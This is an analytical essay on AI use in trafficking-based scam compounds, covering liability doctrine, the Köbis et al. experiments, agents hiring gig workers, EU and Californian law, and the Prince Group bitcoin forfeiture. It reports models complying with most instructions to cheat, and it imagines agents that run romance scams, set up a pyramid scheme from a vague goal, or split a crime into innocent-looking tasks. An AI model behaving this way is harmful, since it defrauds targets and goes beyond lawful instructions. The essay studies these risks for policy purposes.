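Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker sends 1,000 replies a day and a provider charges 1.5 cents for each, partly because the model has to process the whole conversation again every time. Software would cost about $450 a month. If the worker costs the syndicate $300 a month, including food, housing, guards and a share of the trafficker's fee, keeping him is cheaper. If the price of a reply halves, software would cost about $225 and the syndicate would save money by replacing him. Police raids also make workers more expensive, since a dormitory is much easier to find than a program. The researchers therefore expect pressure on the compounds to speed up automation.

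There is little sign that this has happened yet. In July 2026 the UN still described trafficking into the centres as surging, and the Cambodian operation that OpenAI exposed that month was advertising for "chatters". In 2025 OpenAI found that most of the scam operations it banned had added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

Arrests, rather than software, may explain why some scam compounds have emptied. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) describes a site in Kandal province, Cambodia, whose occupants abandoned it in January, when arrests of ringleaders led thousands of workers to walk out of compounds. The United States had been pressing Cambodia to act and had issued 146 sanctions. A second Marketplace programme, *Behind the scenes of an abandoned cyber-scam compound* (2026), reported that fraud operations remained active. To attribute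 a smaller workforce to software, investigators would need to show that a syndicate's staff numbers fell while its takings held up, and nobody has published both figures.

Most signs of automation come from outside the compounds. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI makes it much easier to start a scam phone farm, a bank of phones used for fraud. But the company sells protection against such schemes, and making phone farms easier to start may add new scammers without shrinking any compound. The Chinese dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated is stronger evidence, because it shows that a business can already run this kind of conversation on a large scale.

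### The chain without an operator

If agents replace operators, the greatest benefit would be that traffickers would have less reason to lure people into compounds to type, but this would not free the people already there. A syndicate that no longer needs a worker can still sell him or demand a ransom. One insider's family paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. Some tasks also need a human body. A Vietnamese insider said her managers sat her in front of a laptop that altered her face so she could pose as Chinese or Japanese on video. Gressel and colleagues expect senior staff to keep handling the final stage, in which targets hand over large sums, because mistakes there are so expensive.

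When an agent writes the messages, the arguments about duress and non-punishment no longer apply. The managers who write its instructions would be closest to the harm, followed by the suppliers. A model provider would find it harder to plead ignorance. In the experiment, the model's instructions contained the false life story, the aims, the day's plan and summaries of earlier conversations, which reveal far more than a request to translate one remark about somebody's mother. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a provider that knew this much would deserve more blame.

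That reasoning only covers models that run on the provider's own computers. A syndicate can download an open model and run it privately, so no provider can see the instructions or close the account. The developer of that model would be in roughly the same position as the gun manufacturers that Mexico sued.

Removing the operator also has disadvantages for targets and investigators. Koorimannil smuggled records out of Tai Chang, and some workers have deliberately let targets go. Investigators cannot call a program as a witness against its owner, though a provider's logs may preserve the whole conversation. The woman would also lose the operator's account of what happened.

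### The doctrine of the innocent agent

When someone commits a crime through a person who doesn't understand what they are doing, criminal law already treats the first person as the one who committed it and the second as an innocent agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this with an old English case. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate a little and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, and his wife, who knew nothing of the poison, was innocent.

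In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan said he had believed she consented. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction but upheld Leak's, because Leak had brought the crime about and knew she did not consent.

A coerced operator is not an innocent agent in this sense, because he knows the messages are lies. His manager is guilty as an accomplice or a joint planner, whether or not the operator has an excuse. An AI agent is a simpler case because the law treats it as a thing. A manager who sets it to defraud people has committed the fraud himself, much as someone who sets a deadly trap has done the killing. Blaming the AI is not a defense, and some laws now expressly rule it out.

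The doctrine is less useful when nobody clearly intended the crime. Krook imagines someone who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme. This case is closer to Matthias's responsibility gap than scam software is, because the user may not have wanted what the agent did. But a user can also keep an instruction vague to avoid spelling out what he wants.

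### Experiments on asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people behave when they can delegate tasks to AI. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned one US cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest.

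Other participants had a program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

| How participants gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

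The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same. The less explicitly people had to ask for a lie, the more of them got one.

The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI models, and paid 975 others to act as the human agents. In the die game, people asked humans and machines to cheat about equally often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. In a second game, participants declared their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models obeyed about 60 per cent of such instructions. Human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent across the two games, although refusing cost them money.

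Warnings reduced the models' cheating but usually did not end it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, attached to the user's message. Providers cannot generally use such specific bans, because they would have to predict every lie a customer might want.

The stakes in the experiments were a few cents, nobody had to build a relationship with a target, and the models are now old. The results also matter less for compounds than for other businesses. A syndicate's managers don't need a dial to feel comfortable ordering fraud, and they already beat workers who are reluctant to take part. But most people who want to defraud strangers have no compound and have had to find staff willing to lie. If software does not refuse, they no longer need those staff. The owner of a struggling sales firm might never order an employee to invent a romance, yet might set an agent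 to maximise deposits and not read what it writes.

Thompson's standard would hold that owner responsible if he should have known that lies were likely. Criminal fraud, however, normally requires dishonesty, so a court would first have to decide what he knew or deliberately avoided finding out. The agent's instructions and logs would be better evidence of this than most conversations between a boss and an employee.

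### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work alongside automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this protects the system and those who built it.

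One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged at the start of the accident. Two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed "human error". Elish also discusses the Uber test car that was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver at the wheel but not Uber.

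Coerced operators are in a similar position, since police can usually reach them and rarely reach the managers or the vendor. The comparison is imperfect, because Elish writes about accidents, whereas an operator knows he is helping to commit a fraud, and a threat limits his control more than any machine does. It fits better as software takes over part of the work, because partial automation could make the remaining operators look guiltier while giving them less control. Suppose the man in the simplified case no longer writes to anyone but watches 200 conversations that an agent is running and presses a key when one stalls. He does less of the deceiving and has less chance to let a victim go. Yet a prosecutor who adds up the losses connected with his desk would find far more than before, which could hurt him under any rule that compares the harm he did with the harm he faced.

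In an older experiment, blame shifted the opposite way, from a person to the software. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had 113 students each chat with a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat, and in some conversations the stranger refused to agree on anything. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used a Google app that suggested replies.

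After a failed conversation, WhatsApp users assigned the stranger 83.5 per cent of the responsibility, and users of the Google app assigned 64 per cent. The share they assigned themselves was nearly the same in both groups, so most of the difference went to the AI, although it had written none of the stranger's messages. Each group had only 24 students. Only users of the Google app could assign responsibility to an AI, and having that option may be enough to make people use it.

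The two findings may be compatible. In Elish's cases, a company or regulator had an interest in blaming human error, while the students had none. A scam target who learns that software wrote to her might judge the man at the keyboard less harshly, which could be fair to him. She might also show undeserved leniency toward the manager who bought the software.

### When an agent hires people

Krook is mainly concerned with the reverse arrangement, in which an AI agent gives orders and people carry them out. An agent with access to a payment card can hire workers on ordinary gig platforms. RentAHuman, a site set up for this purpose, lets agents advertise physical tasks. One task was to meet a man called David at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Some users have called the site a scam, so it is better evidence that agents can hire people than that many agents do.

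An AI agent could divide a crime into tasks that look innocent separately. In a scam, it might have different people collect a parcel, receive a payment or appear briefly on a video call. Unlike coerced operators, who know what they are doing but cannot safely refuse, these workers could refuse but would not know they had a reason to, so in law they would be innocent agents. An accomplice must at least know the essential facts that make the act a crime, although deliberately not asking may count as knowing.

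Krook works through five situations and asks who would be criminally liable in each:

| Situation | User | AI developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Only if they knew |
| User orders the crime | Yes | Possibly, if negligent | Only if they knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | Out of reach | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on each one's intent | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
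| Agents instruct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Only if they knew |

Krook also includes the AI itself, which is never liable, and so counts 20 combinations of party and situation. He finds clear liability in only one of them and concludes that the law has a serious gap. The count exaggerates the gap, because five of the combinations involve the AI, which nobody could usefully punish, and because when one person is guilty of a crime, the other parties need not be. The count also doesn't reflect how common each situation is. Someone running a scam normally intends it, so most scams would fall in the second row.

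The third row is the most worrying for the people an agent hires. If the user has hidden behind false accounts, the worker may be the only human the police can find, and Krook expects the police to be under pressure to hold that person responsible. The worker would then be in Elish's moral crumple zone, and may know even less than a plant operator did. Yet Krook proposes making hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, which would make them easy to convict without reaching the person behind the agent. His other suggestion, a duty to take reasonable care, is fairer because it would make someone liable for agreeing to pass on a large unexplained payment, but not for bringing the Pepsi.

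Agents could also hire people to help with the trafficking. A driver who accepts an online job to take the man in the simplified case from an airport to a border town may believe, as the man himself does, that the man is an office worker on his way to a new job.

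## Assigning duties along the chain

A hired driver, a model provider and a tool vendor can each say, often truthfully, that they saw only a small part of a scam. Lawyers have the same difficulty with lawful AI products. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know their purpose but may not know the weaknesses. The paper would leave the main responsibility with the user and give the other companies duties based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

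The main user in a scam chain is the syndicate, which will ignore any duty a regulator gives it, so the useful rules are those that a vendor, a model provider or a police force can follow without its help. Di Girolamo recommends several for further discussion. The others below are inferences from the evidence on what each party can see. Each has a different effect on the man and the woman in the simplified case.

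| Rule | Origin | Effect for the woman | Effect for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on business customers of AI models | Di Girolamo | The vendor might lose its model before she gets a message | Small, since his managers can buy another tool |
| The same checks on the vendor's own customers | Inference | The provider could cut off one syndicate | Investigators might learn who runs the compound |
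| Records that link a message to an account | Inference | Police could start from her messages | Police might learn where he is |
| Abuse reports from anyone, including survivors | Di Girolamo for uniform reporting, inference for who may use it | Helps only if somebody reported the tool earlier | He could report it after he got out |
| Searching seized logs for coercion as well as guilt | Inference | The logs might show where her money went | He might gain evidence for his defence |

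### Identity checks and resale

Banks already have to know who their customers are, and Di Girolamo suggests that AI developers verify identities before giving anyone API access. Based on his findings, a provider that looked up KT's supposed operator in Singapore's register would probably at least have asked questions, but 007TG would probably have passed the check because it could have applied through HiSeven.

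Checking the first customer is therefore not enough. The vendor could also be required to check its own customers and attach a separate code for each of them to every request. The provider could then see which customer sent each request, and cut off a syndicate without closing the accounts of honest exporters. A dishonest vendor could invent codes, so the provider would need to ask for the documents supporting a random sample of them. If one code in ten were false, a sample of 20 would include at least one false code about 88 per cent of the time.

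Confiscated passports are a more serious problem. Managers hold genuine identity documents from dozens of countries and could open an account in the man's name. The check would then lead police to him, so investigators should treat the name on an account as a lead and look for other evidence of who controlled it.

None of this would have affected Okindo, who used the free version of ChatGPT. Extending the checks to free users would require hundreds of millions of people to hand over identity documents. Those documents could leak, a risk that Australia's draft rules also raised. Syndicates could still run open models on their own computers.

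### Tracing a message back to an account

If the woman takes her messages to the police, they won't be able to tell from the words alone which account produced them. Hopkins and colleagues note that different inputs can lead to the same output, so nobody can reliably work backwards from the output to the input. They also note that watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output, has not solved the problem.

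Police would need a record at each step. The provider's record links the text to the vendor's key, the vendor's record links the request to a customer, and a login record links that customer to a place. Di Girolamo more modestly recommends that police document which models and cloud services they find in software under investigation. They would then know which companies to ask, but not who wrote to the woman.

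Providers also have to keep records long enough for victims to report the fraud. OpenAI normally deletes API records after 30 days. If the woman reports the fraud 60 days after she pays, her correspondent's first message is about 81 days old, and a provider that follows this practice has already deleted the whole conversation. Keeping records for 90 days would preserve it, but the provider would also keep every honest customer's requests three times as long.

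A provider could reduce that cost by keeping only a short code computed from the text of each output. Police would compute the code for the woman's message and ask the provider whether it matches any account. But the codes won't match if the man changed even one word before sending, and a greeting such as "good morning" would match thousands of accounts. Searching for several long messages from the same conversation would help with both problems. Governments could use the same method to find the author of a dissident leaflet, so a court should have to approve each search.

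### Reports from survivors and researchers

Di Girolamo wants companies to adopt uniform systems for reporting misuse so that they can cut off criminals faster. These systems would work best if non-customers could use them. A man who has just got out of a compound may have no account with any AI company and know only a program's name and what its icon looked like. He needs a form, in a language he can read, that accepts a photograph of a screen or the address of a crypto wallet. The company would save the relevant records before closing any account, and tell him by a fixed date what it had done.

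A report like this would protect the woman only if an earlier worker had made it before her first message arrived. It could also count against a vendor under the FTC's "reason to know" test, so vendors may prefer not to receive reports. *Cox* shows that companies can ignore notices with little risk under other American rules, so a statute would have to require them to accept and answer notices.

Rivals could abuse the system by filing false reports, which would be an easier way to hurt a competitor than hacking it. They could use AI to write thousands of plausible complaints. Companies should therefore investigate each report instead of closing accounts automatically. They should also leave the reporter's name out of anything they send to police near a compound, because of what happened to the survivor who reported his own case.

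### Searching the monitoring logs for coercion

Police who seize the records of monitoring software such as CloudSeven will look for fraud. Under the rule proposed here, they would also have to look for fines, punishments, debts, refused requests to leave and shifts that no free employee would accept. A prosecutor who charged the man would have to tell the court what the search had covered and give his lawyer the same access to the records.

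English law already has a general version of this duty. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires investigators to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry whether they point towards or away from the suspect. American prosecutors must hand over favourable evidence they hold, but that does not clearly oblige them to search a huge collection of Chinese-language files for it. Without a specific duty, police could hold the man's best evidence and never read it.

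The logs may not survive or may never reach his trial. Many records may be on a vendor's servers rather than in the compound, and a vendor can shut down as suddenly as 007TG did. The country that raids the compound may not share its files with the country that prosecutes him. If the authorities held the logs and did not search them, a judge could give less weight to the prosecution's claim that he worked freely. A search that found no sign of coercion would be only weak evidence that he was free.

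### What present law would reach

Recent laws on AI liability deal mainly with systems that go wrong. Reed and colleagues see no difficulty for regulators when an AI system does what its user wanted, because the user is then plainly responsible. But knowing who is responsible is of little help to regulators when the user is a syndicate they cannot reach.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. The original developer must then supply necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Component suppliers must also agree in writing on what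 help they will give.

The Act lists software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, but not translation. If a vendor sold CloudSeven in the EU, article 25 would require the developers of its AI models to cooperate with the vendor. Article 25 has no effect in Myanmar, because managers there read the reports on the spot. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as a translator that writes to a target in Lisbon, but the translator is not high-risk.

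Article 5 bans systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to push people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm. Di Girolamo observes that the article does not explicitly prohibit the tools scammers use. When the man uses a translation program, he does the deceiving, so the ban probably does not apply to the program. An agent that courts a target for three weeks fits the wording much better, and the ban covers selling such a system as well as using it.

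The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, including AI and other software, without proof of fault. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the woman could not recover her $40,000. She could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness, but she would have to show that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. That would be hard to show for a translator that translates accurately.

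The European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to sue for fault under national law, which in some countries covers financial loss. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI produced. This would have helped the woman very little, because the presumption would have applied only after she had found out whose program wrote to her and proved that a supplier was at fault.

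California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every AI supplier in the chain, but nobody needs that defence when a person carried out the deception. It would stop the owner of the struggling sales firm, who told an agent to maximise deposits, from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but he could still argue that he had not foreseen the fraud.

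| Law | Translation program | Worker-monitoring program | Agent that runs the scam | Helps the woman recover $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 25 | No | Only with a link to the EU | Not usually | No |
| AI Act, article 5 | Probably not | Not for deceiving targets | Probably, if the target is in the EU | Not directly |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Only if defective | Only if defective | Only if defective | No |
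| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Only if the supplier was at fault | Only if the supplier was at fault | Only if the supplier was at fault | In some countries |
| California's AB 316 | Yes, but with little effect | Yes, but with little effect | Yes | Only by removing one defence |

### Fault, presumed fault and no-fault funds

Legislators who wanted to help the woman recover damages from AI suppliers would have to decide what she must prove. Under an ordinary fault rule, she would have to show what the provider or vendor should have done differently, but only the company would have the records she needed.

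In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication, argues that every AI output results from a series of human decisions about the system's objective, training, deployment and use. Courts can grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and what harm it could foresee. When the system is too opaque for a claimant to prove what went wrong, he proposes that courts presume a defect if the harm is of a foreseeable kind. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

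In the simplified case, the model provider could probably rebut the presumption of fault by explaining how it searches for scammers and showing that no design could recognise a friendly remark as fraud. A vendor that sold ban-evasion tools to anonymous customers could not easily show adequate care. Presumed fault therefore suits vendors better than providers, and an honest vendor could rebut it by opening its customer files. Hilbert also thinks a developer's share should fall when a customer strips the safeguards from a model accessed through an API. The provider could not use that argument here, because the vendor removed no safeguards.

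Even a strong presumption does not help a claimant who cannot name the company or serve it with a lawsuit. A no-fault fund avoids this problem by paying everyone with a qualifying loss. Hilbert describes two American models, a vaccine injury fund financed by an excise tax on every dose and the mandatory pooled insurance that nuclear operators pay for. About 60 per cent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert would use such funds alongside fault-based claims.

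Financing a fund for AI scams would be difficult. Reported fraud losses in the United States reached $12.5 billion in 2024, according to Di Girolamo. If AI companies had hypothetical sales of $100 billion a year, a 1 per cent levy would raise $1 billion and cover 8 per cent of those losses. Much of that fraud probably involved no AI, so the fund would have to find out which software each scammer had used, which the woman cannot tell it, or pay for all fraud and charge AI companies for crimes they had no part in. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless providers the same rate, giving neither a reason to improve.

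Hilbert also draws on the American Superfund law on toxic waste, which requires each polluter to show how much of the damage it did not cause. Applied to the scam chain, this rule would be hard on suppliers that can be brought to court. The syndicate and an unregistered vendor would not appear, so the model provider might have to pay for their shares unless it could separate its own contribution from theirs.

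### Who should be repaid from seized assets

The syndicates are the fairest source of money. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* alleges that people held against their will in his compounds ran investment scams that stole billions of dollars. Chen denies the charges.

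The government also sued to take about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. This is a civil forfeiture, a case against the property itself, so the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* names the coins as the defendants. As Mondaq's *Byteing Back* explains, the government does not need a conviction and only has to show that the property is more likely than not connected with crime. The case therefore continued after Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026.

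In late March 2026 the court had still not decided who would get the coins, then worth about $9 billion. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) describes dozens of competing claimants. Chen had asked the judge to dismiss the case, and prosecutors had replied that he had no standing. People who had won judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks said the coins had been mined there. *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin* (Setty, 2026) reports that a New York court had let hundreds of people injured on 11 September 2001 pursue the coins.

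According to the ICIJ article *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*, the Justice Department had rejected many scam victims' claims to the seized cryptocurrency, partly because they could not link their losses to those coins. Some victims could never do so, because someone took the coins from their original wallets in December 2020 and they did not move again until 2024, while some of the frauds in the government's complaint date from 2021 and 2022. Daniel Thornburgh, a lawyer for some of the claimants, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing dozens of former compound workers and found little that connected his clients' payments with the coins.

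In another crypto forfeiture, government lawyers argued that people's transfers to scammers were "made voluntarily nonetheless". This argument concerns ownership. Forfeiture courts mainly protect owners, and someone who hands over money because of a lie may be left with a claim against the swindler instead of ownership of particular coins. Defrauded people can also ask the Justice Department to pay them after a forfeiture, but whether to pay is largely up to the department. L33tz, in *US Wants To Keep 127,000 BTC In Largest Forfeiture in History*, objects that the government's plan for a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve gives it a reason to keep the coins. Lawyers for the defrauded want a special fund to take over the money, and an advocacy group, Operation Shamrock, is seeking legislation.

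Neither ICIJ nor Bloomberg Government mentions a claim by a trafficked worker. Such a claim would be difficult because the Justice Department's rules on payments to victims exclude anyone who knowingly took part in the underlying crime, as the man in the simplified case did. Chen is charged with fraud and money laundering, although prosecutors describe forced labour, so the American provisions that direct a trafficker's forfeited assets to trafficked people probably do not apply.

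Targets have the more direct claim, since some of the money was theirs. But the syndicate also took the man's labour and freedom, and it owes him for both. He would be receiving money he helped to steal if officials based his compensation on what he earned for the syndicate, and American law on restitution for trafficking comes close to requiring this. It values a victim's labour at the minimum wage or at its value to the trafficker, whichever is higher, and in a scam compound the value to the trafficker could include the woman's $40,000. A better measure would be the minimum wage, plus something for injuries and any ransom his family paid.

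Paying workers on that basis need not reduce targets' payments much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund holds $10 million, targets have lost $30 million, and workers have claims of $5 million. If targets are paid first, the woman gets about $13,300 and the man gets nothing. If everyone gets the same proportion of their claim, she gets about $11,400, and a man with a claim of $9,000 gets about $2,600. The fund would have to separate coerced workers from willing ones, which officials already do badly, and deduct any commission a worker had kept. It could check both kinds of claim against seized logs. A target would then have to show that a compound had defrauded her, but would not have to trace her payment coin by coin.

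The seized coins could also be divided using the rise in the price of bitcoin, though this too is an inference and not a proposal from the case. The coins were worth about $3.5 billion when they left their original wallets and about $9 billion in March 2026. Targets could recover their losses first from the earlier value, and the increase could go to workers and the targets of later scams. If the price fell about 60 per cent from its March level, almost nothing would be left for workers and later targets, so the government would have to sell the coins soon after it won the case.
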